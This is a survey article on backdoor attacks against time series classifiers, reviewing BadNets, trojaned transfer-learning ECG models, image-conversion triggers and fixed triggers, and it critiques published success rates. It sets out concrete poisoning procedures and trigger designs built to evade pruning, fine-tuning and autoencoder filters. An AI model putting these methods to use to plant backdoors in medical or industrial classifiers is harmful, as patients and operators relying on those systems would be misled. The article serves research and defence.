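# Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classifiers

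## What a backdoor in a time series classifier is

A backdoor in a time series classifier is a hidden association that an attacker has planted between a pattern, called the trigger, and a label, called the target class. A time series classifier is a model that assigns one label to a whole sequence of measurements, such as a recorded heartbeat, the motion of a smartwatch during a tennis stroke, or a household's electricity use over a day. A backdoored classifier assigns the target class to sequences that contain the trigger. On other sequences it performs about as well as a model without a backdoor, so a user who tests it on ordinary data sees nothing wrong.

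Most research on backdoors concerns images and text. The literature on time series is much smaller. *BadTime* (2025), a paper on attacking forecasting models, lists seven published attacks on classifiers. An attack on a forecaster distorts the values the model predicts for future time steps, whereas an attack on a classifier, as *TimeGuard* (2026) notes, changes a single label for the entire series.

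### Time series classification and the ECG5000 data

A time series *x* consists of *T* time steps. It is univariate if each step has one measurement and multivariate if each step has several, such as readings from the three axes of an accelerometer. The classifier *f* takes the series and returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

ECG5000, a set of 5,000 single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), is a convenient example because it is small and common in this literature. Each heartbeat is a univariate series of 140 values and belongs to one of five classes. The standard split has 500 series for training and 4,500 for testing. The signal comes from PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*, which holds a recording of about 20 hours from each of 15 patients with severe heart failure, sampled 250 times a second. *ECG-TCN*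 (2021), a paper on detecting irregular heartbeats with wearable devices, describes how the compilers made the dataset. The source record contains 92,584 heartbeats, averaging roughly 194 samples each. The compilers cut out each beat, interpolated the beats to equal length, and drew 5,000 at random.

The five classes are normal beats, two kinds of premature ventricular contraction (an early beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart), supraventricular premature or ectopic beats, and unclassified beats. The class sizes are very uneven, and one class has only two series in the training set. The labels are also less reliable than they look because, according to PhysioNet, an automated detector produced the annotations in the source database and nobody corrected them by hand. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all the beats to one recording of one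 patient. A high score on ECG5000 therefore means that a model recognises other beats from that recording, and is little evidence of how well it would do on another person.

ECG5000 belongs to the UCR archive, which researchers usually use to test univariate classifiers. The archive grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). The UEA archive adds 30 multivariate datasets, and newer collections such as MONSTER and Multiverse are larger. Backdoor experiments take most of their data from such archives and inherit their defects. Swelam and colleagues examined the origin of every UCR dataset and concluded that 52 of the 128 pose no real prediction problem, and that in 41 the test set is not independent of the training set. Some contain outlines of images or light spectra instead of time series.

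*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), one of the main studies of backdoors in this field, used eight UCR datasets. Six of them, including ECG5000, are on the list of 52. The experiments still test whether a trigger can control a model, since a model can acquire a backdoor while learning an artificial task, but the use of these datasets limits what the results imply about medical or industrial systems in use.

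The classifiers in these experiments are neural networks of three families:

- Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series and respond to local shapes, such as the spike in a heartbeat. The plain convolutional network (CNN), the temporal convolutional network (TCN) and ResNet belong here.
- Recurrent networks read the series one step at a time and update an internal state as they go. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the best known.
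- Attention-based networks learn how much weight to give to different parts of the series. The example in this literature is DynamicConv, which combines attention with local convolutions.

Jiang and colleagues measured accuracies on ECG5000 of 94.6% for a TCN, 93.9% for a ResNet and 94.1% for an LSTM before any attack. On a dataset this small, the choice of architecture hardly affects accuracy on clean data.

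### BadNets, the model for later attacks

Time series researchers adapted the backdoor design from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who pays an outside company to train a neural network. The user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights, and accepts the model only if it reaches a required accuracy on data the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer must therefore deliver a model that passes this check but still misclassifies inputs when the trainer wants it to.

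The attack works like two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classifier whenever the trigger appears. The trainer cannot add a second network, because the user fixed the architecture. Gu and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could make the user's one network perform both functions. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on all the original images and the copies together.

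The first experiment used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. For every pair of digits, the network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of triggered images. Its first layer contained filters that responded specifically to the trigger. A second experiment used traffic signs, with a small image the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

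The corner pixel works partly because that corner is always dark in clean images, as the researchers had confirmed, so no clean digit can set off the backdoor. A digit image has 784 pixels, many of them blank, while a heartbeat in ECG5000 has 140 values, all of which carry signal. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lack of room makes triggers borrowed from images easier to notice and less effective on time series.

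### The formal definition

Let *D* be the clean training series with their correct labels *y*, and let *P* be the poisoned samples, which are training examples that carry the trigger and have the target class *t* as their label. To make a poisoned sample, the attacker takes a series *x* and combines it with a trigger *p* by addition, subtraction or replacement. The result is *x′*. Training then looks for the weights *θ* that solve

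minimise over *θ*:  Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), summed over *D*  +  Σ ℓ(*f*(*x′*), *t*), summed over *P*

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the listed label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states nearly the same objective but pairs every clean series with a triggered one. In most poisoning experiments, *P* is much smaller than *D*.

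The same weights have to keep both sums low. Suppose *D* contains an abnormal heartbeat with its correct label, and *P* contains a copy with the trigger added and the label "normal". The two series differ only by the trigger, so the network can fit both labels only if its output depends on that difference. It could memorise the individual poisoned samples, which would be useless to the attacker, or learn a general rule that the trigger means "normal". Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only with new data, so they measure both of the attacker's goals on test series not used in training.

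The attacker wants *f*(*x*) = *y* for clean test inputs and *f*(*x′*) = *t* for triggered ones. Clean accuracy measures the first goal as the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate measures the second as the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If a backdoored model labels 4,140 of the 4,500 test beats in ECG5000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. Suppose the target class is normal and the experimenter adds the trigger to all 4,500 beats. If the model then labels 4,050 of them normal, the attack success rate is 90%, although that count includes beats that were normal to begin with.

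In a dataset as imbalanced as ECG5000, a model can also misclassify every example of a rare class with little effect on its overall clean accuracy. *ECG-TCN* reports balanced accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy for this reason. The backdoor studies by Jiang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues rely on ordinary accuracy.

### Poisoning ECG5000 at a rate of 10%

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Jiang and colleagues set it at 10% and used the first class of each dataset as the target. For ECG5000, that is the normal beat in the class order that *ECG-TCN* uses. With the standard split, the attack works as follows.

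1. The attacker draws 50 of the 500 training series at random.
2. The attacker adds the trigger, for example a faint ripple, to the 140 values of each of the 50.
3. The attacker changes the label of all 50 to "normal". Some were normal already, and for those only the signal changes.
4. Someone trains a classifier on the resulting 500 series, of which 450 are untouched.
5. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an abnormal beat, and the classifier reports it as normal.

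The draw can accidentally damage the training data for the rarest class, which has only two training series. There is about a 19% chance that at least one of them is among the 50, and then half or all of the class's training series would carry the wrong label.

Studies differ in how they count and place the poisoned samples. Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added triggered copies, which here would give 550 series, about 9% of them poisoned. Jiang and colleagues also kept the originals when the attacker controlled training, but not when the attacker could only poison data, and they suspected that leaving them out lowered clean accuracy. They also used tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, so their runs did not contain exactly these 50 series. Huang and colleagues trained with 50% backdoor data, which they called an ideal scenario for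 the attacker. A success rate at 50% does not show what an attacker could do by adding a few dozen altered heartbeats to someone else's dataset.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary data poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at test time to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The alteration exploits a weakness the model already has, which Gu and colleagues compare to a bug in non-malicious software. A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker puts into the model, so the attacker can choose the trigger freely. To fool an untampered sign detector with stickers, an attacker has to find a design that the detector happens to misread. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a plain yellow square and train the network to respond to it.

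One way to check whether a backdoor is responsible is to give the same altered input to a model trained without tampering. If that model also outputs the target class, a backdoor isn't needed to explain the result. The check is clear-cut when the trigger is a yellow square, but much less so when an algorithm computes a separate trigger for each input.

Like a backdoor, ordinary data poisoning works through the training set, but it causes errors on ordinary inputs. Early attacks of this type taught spam filters to block legitimate messages. Gu and colleagues discuss later work on collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A user with a validation set would notice these errors at once and discard the model. The same test would not reveal a backdoor, because the validation set does not contain the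 trigger.

### What the attacker can change

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows and can change. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three threat models for backdoors. They tested the two that involve poisoned data and left the third, in which the attacker edits a finished model, to future work.

| Threat model | What the attacker changes | Typical situation | What the attacker must still do at test time |
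|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning data only | A small share of the training series and their labels | The victim collects data from outside sources and trains the model | Insert the trigger into the signal, using a pattern or generator from the poisoning stage, without a copy of the victim's model |
| Controlling training | The data, the training procedure and the weights | The victim downloads a model or pays for training | Insert the trigger into the signal; the attacker has a copy of the model and can compute triggers against it |
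| Altering a finished model | The weights of an honestly trained model | Someone tampers with a model file after training | Insert the trigger to which the altered weights respond; the attacker has a copy of those weights |

The boundaries are not sharp. Gu and colleagues allowed their dishonest trainer to set weights by hand, and tested this in one experiment. They backdoored a network for American traffic signs, then simulated a user retraining part of it on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before handing over the American network, accuracy after retraining fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. A careful user might notice the drop on clean images.

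Under every threat model, the backdoor does nothing until the trigger reaches the classifier. An attacker can add a trigger to a stop sign with a sticky note, but adding one to a heartbeat recording requires changing the measurements themselves, at the sensor, in transmission or in the stored file. A fixed trigger is the same for every input, so the attacker may only need to be able to write to the signal. A sample-specific trigger is computed separately for each input, so the attacker must also read the signal first. For example, the neural network that Jiang and colleagues use to generate triggers takes the complete series as its input, so the attacker would have to intercept the whole heartbeat and alter it with the generator before it reached the classifier. The method of Huang and colleagues also requires a copy of the backdoored model, because it optimises each test trigger against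 that model.

The experiments skip most of this work because they add the trigger to series that the archives supply already cut out and prepared. In a hospital monitor, a trigger that entered at the electrode would have to survive filtering, beat detection and any resampling before it reached the classifier.

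## Turning signals into images to reuse image backdoors

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) presents one of the earliest backdoor attacks on time series. The attack converts electrocardiograms into images to reuse methods designed for image networks. *BadTime* calls this attack BackTransfer and credits it with introducing backdoors to pre-trained time series classifiers.

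In transfer learning, a developer takes a "teacher" network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and adapts it into a "student" network for a new task, using a small dataset. Typically the developer copies the teacher's first layers, freezes their weights and retrains the rest. Medical developers have a reason to use transfer learning because labelled recordings are scarce.

An attacker who alters a teacher and republishes it can backdoor student models without seeing their training data. If the frozen layers turn a triggered input into the same internal values as a genuine example of the target class, the later layers cannot distinguish the two, however the developer trains them. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the teacher's architecture and weights and has a public dataset of similar signals, but lacks the original training data. This is the threat model in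 which someone alters a finished model. In a stronger version, the attacker can also change the student while the developer adapts it.

### Two conversions of a heartbeat

The ECG classifiers in the study detect irregular heartbeats from images made in one of two ways. The first method draws the heartbeat as a curve on a blank background. The second cuts the recording at the peaks of the heartbeats, resamples each piece to a standard length, and writes the values row by row into an *n* by *n* grid, so that each pixel represents a measured voltage. Wang and colleagues call the drawn curve "2-D" and the reshaped series "1-D", although the network receives a two-dimensional image in both cases.

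They describe the classifier for both conversions as a VGG network, a convolutional design from image recognition whose filters cover small squares of pixels. A filter responds to the local shape of the line when the image is a drawn curve. On a reshaped series, it combines values that are close together in time within each row with values directly above or below them, which are 28 time steps away if each row holds 28 values.

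### How the attack alters the teacher

Much of the design comes from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, in which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) backdoored already trained networks for tasks such as face and speech recognition without the networks' training data. They made the trigger activate a neuron inside the network, then strengthened the connection from that neuron to the target class. In one face recognition test, a trigger aimed at an internal neuron worked on 100% of images from the original dataset, compared with 18.7% for a trigger aimed directly at the target class's output neuron. Wang and colleagues kept this plan but modified each step to withstand defences.

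The first step is to choose the neurons. A defender may prune the network, which removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean data, or fine-tune it, which mainly changes neurons that are active on clean data. So Wang and colleagues looked for neurons between these extremes. They deleted neurons in order of average activation on clean public data, starting with the lowest. They took as candidates the neurons they reached once accuracy had begun to fall, since a defender would probably stop pruning by then. They also retrained the network on clean data and checked that the candidates' weights had changed little.

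The second step is to compute a trigger that excites the chosen neurons. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary heartbeats reconstructs them well and reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so a defender can place one in front of the classifier as a filter. To get past this filter, the attacker minimises

*λ*₁ Σ (*v*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)² + *λ*₂ *R*

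where *f*ⱼ is the current value of chosen neuron *j*, *v*ⱼ is the value the attacker wants it to have, and *R* is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two aims. Gradient descent adjusts the trigger's values in small steps that lower the total, while a mask keeps everything outside a chosen zone at zero. In one comparison, this procedure raised a selected neuron's value from 0 to about 100, whereas a randomly selected neuron stayed at 0.

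The result is a fixed trigger. *BadTime* describes the triggers as triangular waveforms, but Wang and colleagues themselves say that the optimisation determines the shape.

The third step is to retrain part of the network. The attacker has no training data, so they generate an input for each class. They start from the average of many public heartbeats and change it by gradient descent until the network assigns it to that class with a confidence close to 1. They then add the trigger to a copy of each input and label the copies with the target class.

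Training on these pairs changes only those weights between the chosen neurons and the output that strongly affect the target class on triggered inputs and have little effect on other inputs. The attacker trains a pruned version of the network, so that the backdoor does not depend on neurons a defender would remove, and then restores the pruned neurons. The finished network has its original architecture and most of its original weights.

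### The ECG results

Wang and colleagues used 44 records from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, with 100,389 beats in five classes. They describe a training set of 245 beats common to all patients (75 each of the normal, supraventricular and ventricular types, 13 fusion beats and 7 unclassifiable ones) plus beats from the first five minutes of each patient's record. They tested on the remaining 25 minutes. This design used less than 1% of all beats for training. They also write that 80% of the ECG data formed an "original" set and the rest an "external" set, but they don't explain how this split fits the patient-by-patient design.

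The attack's goal was to make abnormal beats pass as normal. As Wang and colleagues describe the test, they counted only beats with a diagnosed disorder and left out those that were normal from the start. With no defence in place, the results were:

| Conversion | Attack success, original set | Attack success, external set | Clean accuracy | Loss of accuracy relative to the untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
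| Drawn curve | 94.7% | 99.8% | 78.2% | 2.8% |
| Reshaped series | 91.3% | 98.4% | 90.8% | 1.5% |

The abstract gives an accuracy of 97.2% on time series. This appears to be 100% minus the 2.8% loss for drawn curves, which would make it the share of the untampered model's accuracy that the backdoored model kept. The backdoored model labelled only 78.2% of clean drawn heartbeats correctly. The untampered model would have scored about 80%, by the paper's definition of the loss.

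The abstract also reports that the attack improved success rates on time series by 27.1% to 56.1% in the presence of pruning or retraining defences. This compares the full attack with versions of the same attack that lack one component. The detailed results, all for drawn curves, are:

| Version of the attack | Attack success, original set | Attack success, external set | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
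| Full attack | 93.3% | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| Randomly selected neurons | 45.1% | 71.4% | 75.9% |
| No retraining designed to resist defences | 38.2% | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| No autoencoder in trigger generation | 45.4% | 33.8% | 75.8% |

Both ends of the range in the abstract are one percentage point too high. The smallest gain over random neuron selection is 26.1 points, and the largest gain from the special retraining is 55.1. The comparison without the autoencoder concerns a different defence, which filters inputs, and lies outside that range.

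These comparisons suggest that each component helps, but they don't measure how much a defence weakens the full attack. The paper gives the same success rates for the full attack in all three comparisons, although the defences differ. In a separate, more informative test, pruning cut the success rate to 40% only after clean accuracy had fallen below 40%.

The ECG evidence has two other gaps. The external set is a fifth of the same database, so it does not represent another hospital or device. The results also omit the untampered model's response to triggered beats. Because the attacker computes the trigger from that model's neurons, some of the attack's success could come from a weakness the model had before retraining.

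### Which image triggers correspond to a signal

Suppose a conversion *C* turns a heartbeat signal *x* into an image *C*(*x*). Pasting a patch onto this image gives a new image *J*. An attacker who controls only the sensor can change *x* but cannot edit the image, so they can produce *J* only if some signal *x′* satisfies *C*(*x′*) = *J*. Whether such a signal exists depends on *C*.

When a signal is reshaped into an image, a trigger added to the image always has an equivalent in the original list of numbers. For example, a heartbeat of 784 samples can be written row by row into a 28 by 28 grid. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner then corresponds to four bursts of four samples in the signal, starting 28 samples apart (1–4, 29–32, 57–60 and 85–88).

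The bursts may still be hard to produce at an electrode. A typical heartbeat in the source record of ECG5000 has about 194 samples, so stretching it to 784 values by interpolation would make each burst about as long as one real measurement. Changing one measurement also changes the interpolated values on either side, so the bursts would have sloping edges where the patch has sharp ones.

Where the software cuts the heartbeat also matters. If it cuts one step earlier, every value moves one pixel to the right. A patch against the right edge of the grid would split, and its last column would reappear at the left edge, one row lower.

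Wang and colleagues suggested a trigger zone of *k* full rows for reshaped series, which avoids the scattered bursts. Two full 28-pixel rows form a continuous stretch of 56 samples, which is much closer to a disturbance that could occur in a recording.

A drawn curve is more restrictive because a heartbeat has only one voltage at each moment, so its picture has one line running from left to right. No signal could produce a square patch on the blank background above the line, because the heart would need two voltages at the same time. A real spike could reach the same spot, but the picture would also show the line rising to it and falling back. Very small changes to the signal may not appear at all. If a picture 128 pixels high covers a range of 2 millivolts, each pixel represents about 0.016 millivolts, and a ripple much smaller than that can leave the picture unchanged.

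An attacker at the sensor can thus use only image triggers that map back to a signal. An attacker who edits the picture after the conversion does not have this limit, but needs access to the software between the monitor and the classifier. Wang and colleagues show some ECG triggers as time series, but they report no test in which a triggered signal enters at a sensor and passes through the conversion. Their results under defences all come from drawn curves, so they are evidence about altered pictures of heartbeats. The success rates of 91.3% and 98.4% on reshaped series are better evidence about altered signals.

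### Spectrograms

A spectrogram is a picture of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. To make one, software divides the signal into short, usually overlapping segments and computes the strength and phase (the wave's position within its cycle) of each frequency in every segment. The picture shows strength as brightness, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. This conversion is common in speech recognition.

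A bright rectangle in a spectrogram corresponds roughly to a short sound within a band of frequencies, so an image patch has a more natural counterpart in a spectrogram than in a drawn curve. The correspondence is rarely exact because the segments overlap, so the same samples contribute to several columns and the columns cannot vary independently. If each segment overlaps the next by half, the strengths and phases together contain about twice as many numbers as the signal has samples.

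*DiffPhase* (2022), a paper on reconstructing sound from spectrograms, defines a spectrogram with phases as "consistent" if converting it to a signal and back returns the same spectrogram. Only consistent spectrograms correspond to a signal. *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019) warns that an artificial spectrogram can look correct and still be far from the spectrogram of any real signal. The change in the spectrogram after converting it to sound and back measures this distance. For a backdoor, this change would indicate how much of an image trigger is lost when an attacker tries to play it as sound.

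Liu and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that recognises spoken numbers from spectrograms. Editing the spectrogram directly could have changed the content of the speech, so they converted each spectrogram to audio, added a short noise, and converted the result back, a process they describe as lossy. The attack worked on 82.8% of recordings from the original dataset when the noise lasted 5% of the recording, 96.3% at 10%, and 100% at 15%. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) reproduces an example from this group's speech data, where the trigger appears as white noise at the left edge of the spectrogram. Unlike a pasted square, this band corresponds to an actual sound at the start of the recording.

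Most later attacks on speech models also edit the sound itself. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) sorts them into those that add noise or small perturbations to the recording and those that change an element of the speech, such as its pitch or timbre. The software then computes the spectrogram from an actual signal, so every resulting image is attainable. Other attacks edit the transformed signal instead. In *GDBack* (2026), PhaseBack sets chosen parts of the phase to predefined values, and StealthPhase copies phase patterns from other speech. Consistency is a concern for both because a signal rebuilt from edited phases may not have exactly the phases the attacker chose.

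In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026), the attacker can trigger the backdoor only by playing a sound near the microphone. Like Wang and colleagues, Yun and colleagues alter a pre-trained model that other developers will adapt. The triggers are everyday sounds such as a siren or a barking dog, and training inserts them at random points so that the attacker need not time the sound to the speech. The attacker does not know the later task, so the backdoor has no target class and worsens the model's output in general. The researchers also checked that the triggers had little effect on models built from the untampered version, a comparison missing from the ECG study. The attack worked in physical tests as well as on digital recordings.

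*The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (Loupa, Argyriou and Liu, 2025) describes a similar attack on a system that identifies a person's movements from reflected radio waves. Altering the transmitted wave changed the spectrogram at the receiver and caused a convolutional network to misclassify the movement. The attack happens at test time and the model has no backdoor, but it shows that an attacker can control a spectrogram through the physical signal alone.

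### Gramian angular fields

A Gramian angular field is an image that compares every time step with every other. *Imaging Time-Series to Improve Classification and Imputation* (Wang and Oates, 2015) introduced it so that image networks could classify time series. The conversion is still used, and *Composite Gramian Angular Field for Time-Series Classification* (Bogunović, Mladenović and Granić) recently combined its two main versions into one image.

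The conversion first rescales the series so that its values lie between 0 and 1, and turns each value *x*ᵢ into an angle *φ*ᵢ whose cosine is *x*ᵢ. In the summation version, the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

*G*ᵢⱼ = cos(*φ*ᵢ + *φ*ⱼ) = *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − √(1 − *x*ᵢ²) √(1 − *x*ⱼ²)

On the main diagonal, where *i* equals *j*, this becomes 2*x*ᵢ² − 1. Since *x*ᵢ is not negative, the diagonal alone is enough to recover the rescaled series. Wang and Oates note that rescaling to values between −1 and 1 instead loses this one-to-one relationship. A value and its negative then give the same diagonal pixel.

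The diagonal also determines the rest of the image, which rules out most patches. Suppose two samples have the values 0.6 and 0.8. Their diagonal pixels are −0.28 and 0.28, and the pixel for the pair is 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If a patch sets that pixel to 1 and leaves the diagonal alone, no series produces the image, because the pixel can equal 1 only if both samples equal 1.

A trigger that comes from a signal therefore has a very different shape from a corner patch, since changing one sample affects a full row and a full column. In a 28 by 28 field, changing four samples can alter 208 of the 784 pixels, while a 4 by 4 patch alters 16. If the trigger also changes the highest or lowest value of the series, the rescaling changes too, and the whole image may change with it.

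No backdoor attack on Gramian angular fields appears to have been published. The closest work is a test-time attack by Chen, Shur and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020), on a network that recognises eight patterns in currency prices. An earlier paper, *Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020), perturbed the diagonal of Gramian angular fields to check whether a network relied on the same part of a price chart as people do. Chen and colleagues multiplied each diagonal pixel by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01, recalculated the price series from the diagonal, and computed a new image from that series, so every image they tested corresponded to a series. The attack succeeded on 70.9% of examples, and on 62.6% after they added perturbed examples to the training data. Small changes that keep the image consistent with a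 price series can evidently mislead such a network, though this does not show how easily it would learn a backdoor.

Wang and Oates also proposed the Markov transition field, which is much harder to reverse. It sorts the values of a series into bins, such as low, middle and high, and counts how often the series moves from one bin to another. The pixel in row *i* and column *j* is the frequency of moves from sample *i*'s bin to sample *j*'s bin. Many different series share the same image, and Wang and Oates found it very hard to recover even a rough version of the original signal. An attacker at the sensor would have to search for a signal whose image contains the trigger, and such a signal may not exist for an arbitrary patch.

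## Fixed triggers on the raw signal

An attacker can avoid the limits of image conversion by adding a pattern directly to the signal. The simplest such pattern is a fixed trigger. Jiang and colleagues argue that fixed triggers suit images much better than time series, and the simple triggers they tested performed poorly. Two later studies reached higher success rates with similar patterns, but some of those rates appear to come from classifiers that had stopped distinguishing between classes.

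### The argument from low dimension

A pattern of a given size is arguably easier to notice in a short time series than in an image because it alters a larger share of the input values. Seven altered values make up 5% of a heartbeat in ECG5000 but less than 1% of an image of a handwritten digit.

A series also has few values that an attacker can change independently without making the signal look wrong. Each measurement is related to its neighbours in time, so a sudden jump stands out even if the new value is within the normal range.

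These two premises explain only why a fixed trigger would be conspicuous. To explain why a classifier would also fail to learn it, Jiang and colleagues claim that the peaks and troughs of the clean signal drown out a short, steep pattern during training. They add that time series are so diverse, from share prices to heart rates, that one pattern is unlikely to work on all of them. They conclude that an effective trigger should change the signal smoothly along its whole length and adapt to each series, and they built a neural network to generate such triggers.

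The argument depends mostly on the claim that the signal drowns out a fixed trigger. In *BadNets*, a single bright pixel was enough because that pixel was always dark in clean images. A shape that never occurs in the clean data could serve the same purpose in a short series, so having few input values does not by itself prevent a classifier from learning a fixed trigger.

### Three simple triggers

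Jiang and colleagues tested three designs on 13 datasets, with a poisoning rate of 10%:

- **Fixed block.** The attacker changes 5% of the time steps, at the start of the series, so that they alternate between the highest and lowest values of the signal.
- **Covered peaks.** The attacker places the same kind of pattern over one or more peaks or troughs. The pattern is fixed, but its position depends on the series.
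- **Powerline noise.** The attacker imitates the interference that mains electricity causes in ECG recordings. A short noise pattern repeats along the whole series in every channel, with an amplitude of 10% of the signal's range.

The researchers trained three classifiers (TCN, ResNet and LSTM) on each dataset, which gives 39 results per trigger:

| Trigger | Range of attack success | Average attack success | Attack success on ECG5000 (TCN) | Clean accuracy on ECG5000 (TCN) |
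|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block | 42.5–62.4% | 52.2% | 56.1% | 88.2% |
| Covered peaks | 44.2–62.0% | 53.9% | 55.9% | 85.0% |
| Powerline noise | 64.3–80.6% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 89.6% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the noise's advantage to its smoother transitions. However, the noise alters every time step, whereas the other two patterns alter one in twenty, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of covering the whole series.

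They also examined one series from the BirdChicken dataset with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that most influence a classifier's output. The fixed block barely changed the highlighted regions. Doubling the block to 10% of the series, or doubling the noise amplitude, still did not produce the target class. This fits the idea that the clean signal drowns out the trigger, but it comes from only one of the dataset's 40 series.

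The number of input values does not explain the low success rates. Series in the Haptics dataset have 1,092 steps, more than an image of a handwritten digit has pixels, yet the fixed block succeeded on only 44.5% to 46.3% of them. Having too few poisoned samples could explain some of the results, but not all of them. A classifier for BirdChicken was trained on at most four, but a classifier for ElectricDevices, a dataset of household electricity use, was trained on at least 800, and the block still succeeded less than half the time.

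### Counting series that already belong to the target class

An attack success rate near 50% is hard to interpret when a dataset has two classes. Suppose a test set has 50 series in each class, and a classifier labels all 100 correctly and ignores the trigger. The success rate is 50% if the experimenter adds the trigger to all 100 series and counts how many receive the target label, but zero if the experimenter counts only the 50 series from outside the target class.

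Eight of the 13 datasets have two classes, and the fixed block averaged 54.0% on them. ECG5000 has five classes, but the target was its normal class, which appears to make up 58.4% of the standard test set. A classifier that ignored the trigger could therefore score close to the 55% to 56% that the block achieved there.

Jiang and colleagues do not state whether they counted series from the target class in the success rate, but their tests of defences suggest they did not. After they pruned neurons from the models, the fixed block and the covered peaks succeeded less than 2% of the time, and clean accuracy hardly changed. With two classes, a model that still classifies well must give the target label to many series from the target class, so including them would have kept the success rate near 50%. The researchers may also have left out series that the model misclassified anyway.

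If the same rule applied throughout, the two patterns redirected about half of the series they could have. This is a poor result for an attacker, but the trigger did have an effect. On datasets with many classes, the effect is clear under either rule. With ten spoken digits, the fixed block scored 52.4% to 56.7%, whereas a trigger that the classifier ignored would score around 10% if the digits were equally common.

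### A segment of random noise

Huang and colleagues tested a fixed trigger called the static attack, which replaces 15 consecutive time steps with Gaussian noise. Each class has its own noise segment. They gave every poisoned sample a randomly chosen wrong label, so the classifier had to learn which segment went with which class. This is harder than learning one trigger for one target, although half of the training data carried a trigger.

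Average success ranged from 44.8% on UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, to 86.4% on ElectricDevices. The averages conceal large differences between classifiers:

| Classifier | Attack success on ElectricDevices | Attack success on UWave |
|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, a recurrent network that reads in both directions | 97.8% | 28.4% |
| LSTM | 98.5% | 15.9% |
| CNN | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| TCN | 98.5% | 56.8% |
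| DynamicConv | 39.0% | 23.9% |
| Average | 86.4% | 44.8% |

The result on ElectricDevices is strong evidence that networks can learn fixed triggers on short series. Each series has 96 values, the fewest of any dataset Huang and colleagues used, and with seven classes, guessing would succeed about one time in seven. Jiang and colleagues' fixed block reached only 47.1% with a TCN and 46.5% with an LSTM on the same dataset. Huang and colleagues used a longer trigger and five times the poisoning rate, either of which could explain the gap.

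Trigger length may also explain part of the difference between the datasets. Fifteen steps cover 16% of a series in ElectricDevices but 5% of one in UWave, which has 315 steps. The average success rate on UWave is close to the 42.5% to 46.2% that Jiang and colleagues measured with a block of the same relative size on gesture data of the same length. A trigger that covers a sixth of the signal is also easier to notice, as the argument from low dimension implies.

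Length cannot be the whole explanation, however. Each series in RacketSports, a set of smartwatch recordings of racket strokes, has only 30 steps, so the noise replaces half of it. The average success rate was still only 71.5%, and the CNN's was 32.8%, compared with 98.9% on UWave.

The models learned the trigger partly by memorising the training series. On RacketSports, it worked on 90.9% of the training series but 71.5% of the test series. Clean accuracy also fell, from an average of 78.6% to 60.5% on UWave. Huang and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to a mismatch between the trigger's frequencies and those each model is sensitive to.

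The random labels prevent a classifier that gives every input the same label from getting a misleadingly high success rate. With *k* equally common classes, that label matches the chosen target with probability 1/*k*, which is 12.5% for the eight gestures in UWave. The LSTM's 15.9% is barely above this level.

On Eye, a two-class dataset that records whether a person's eyes are open or closed, the LSTM's clean accuracy fell from 97.5% without an attack to 50.0% with one, and the attack success rate was also 50.0%. The attacked LSTM most likely gave every series the same label. Excluding this result would raise the average success rate on Eye from 85.0% to 93.8%.

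### An attack without the training data

*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed trigger to an already trained classifier. The attacker has the model but not its training data, and does not know what kind of signal the model classifies. Retraining the model on unrelated data could teach it the trigger but would probably worsen its performance on ordinary inputs. Most of the method is designed to limit this damage.

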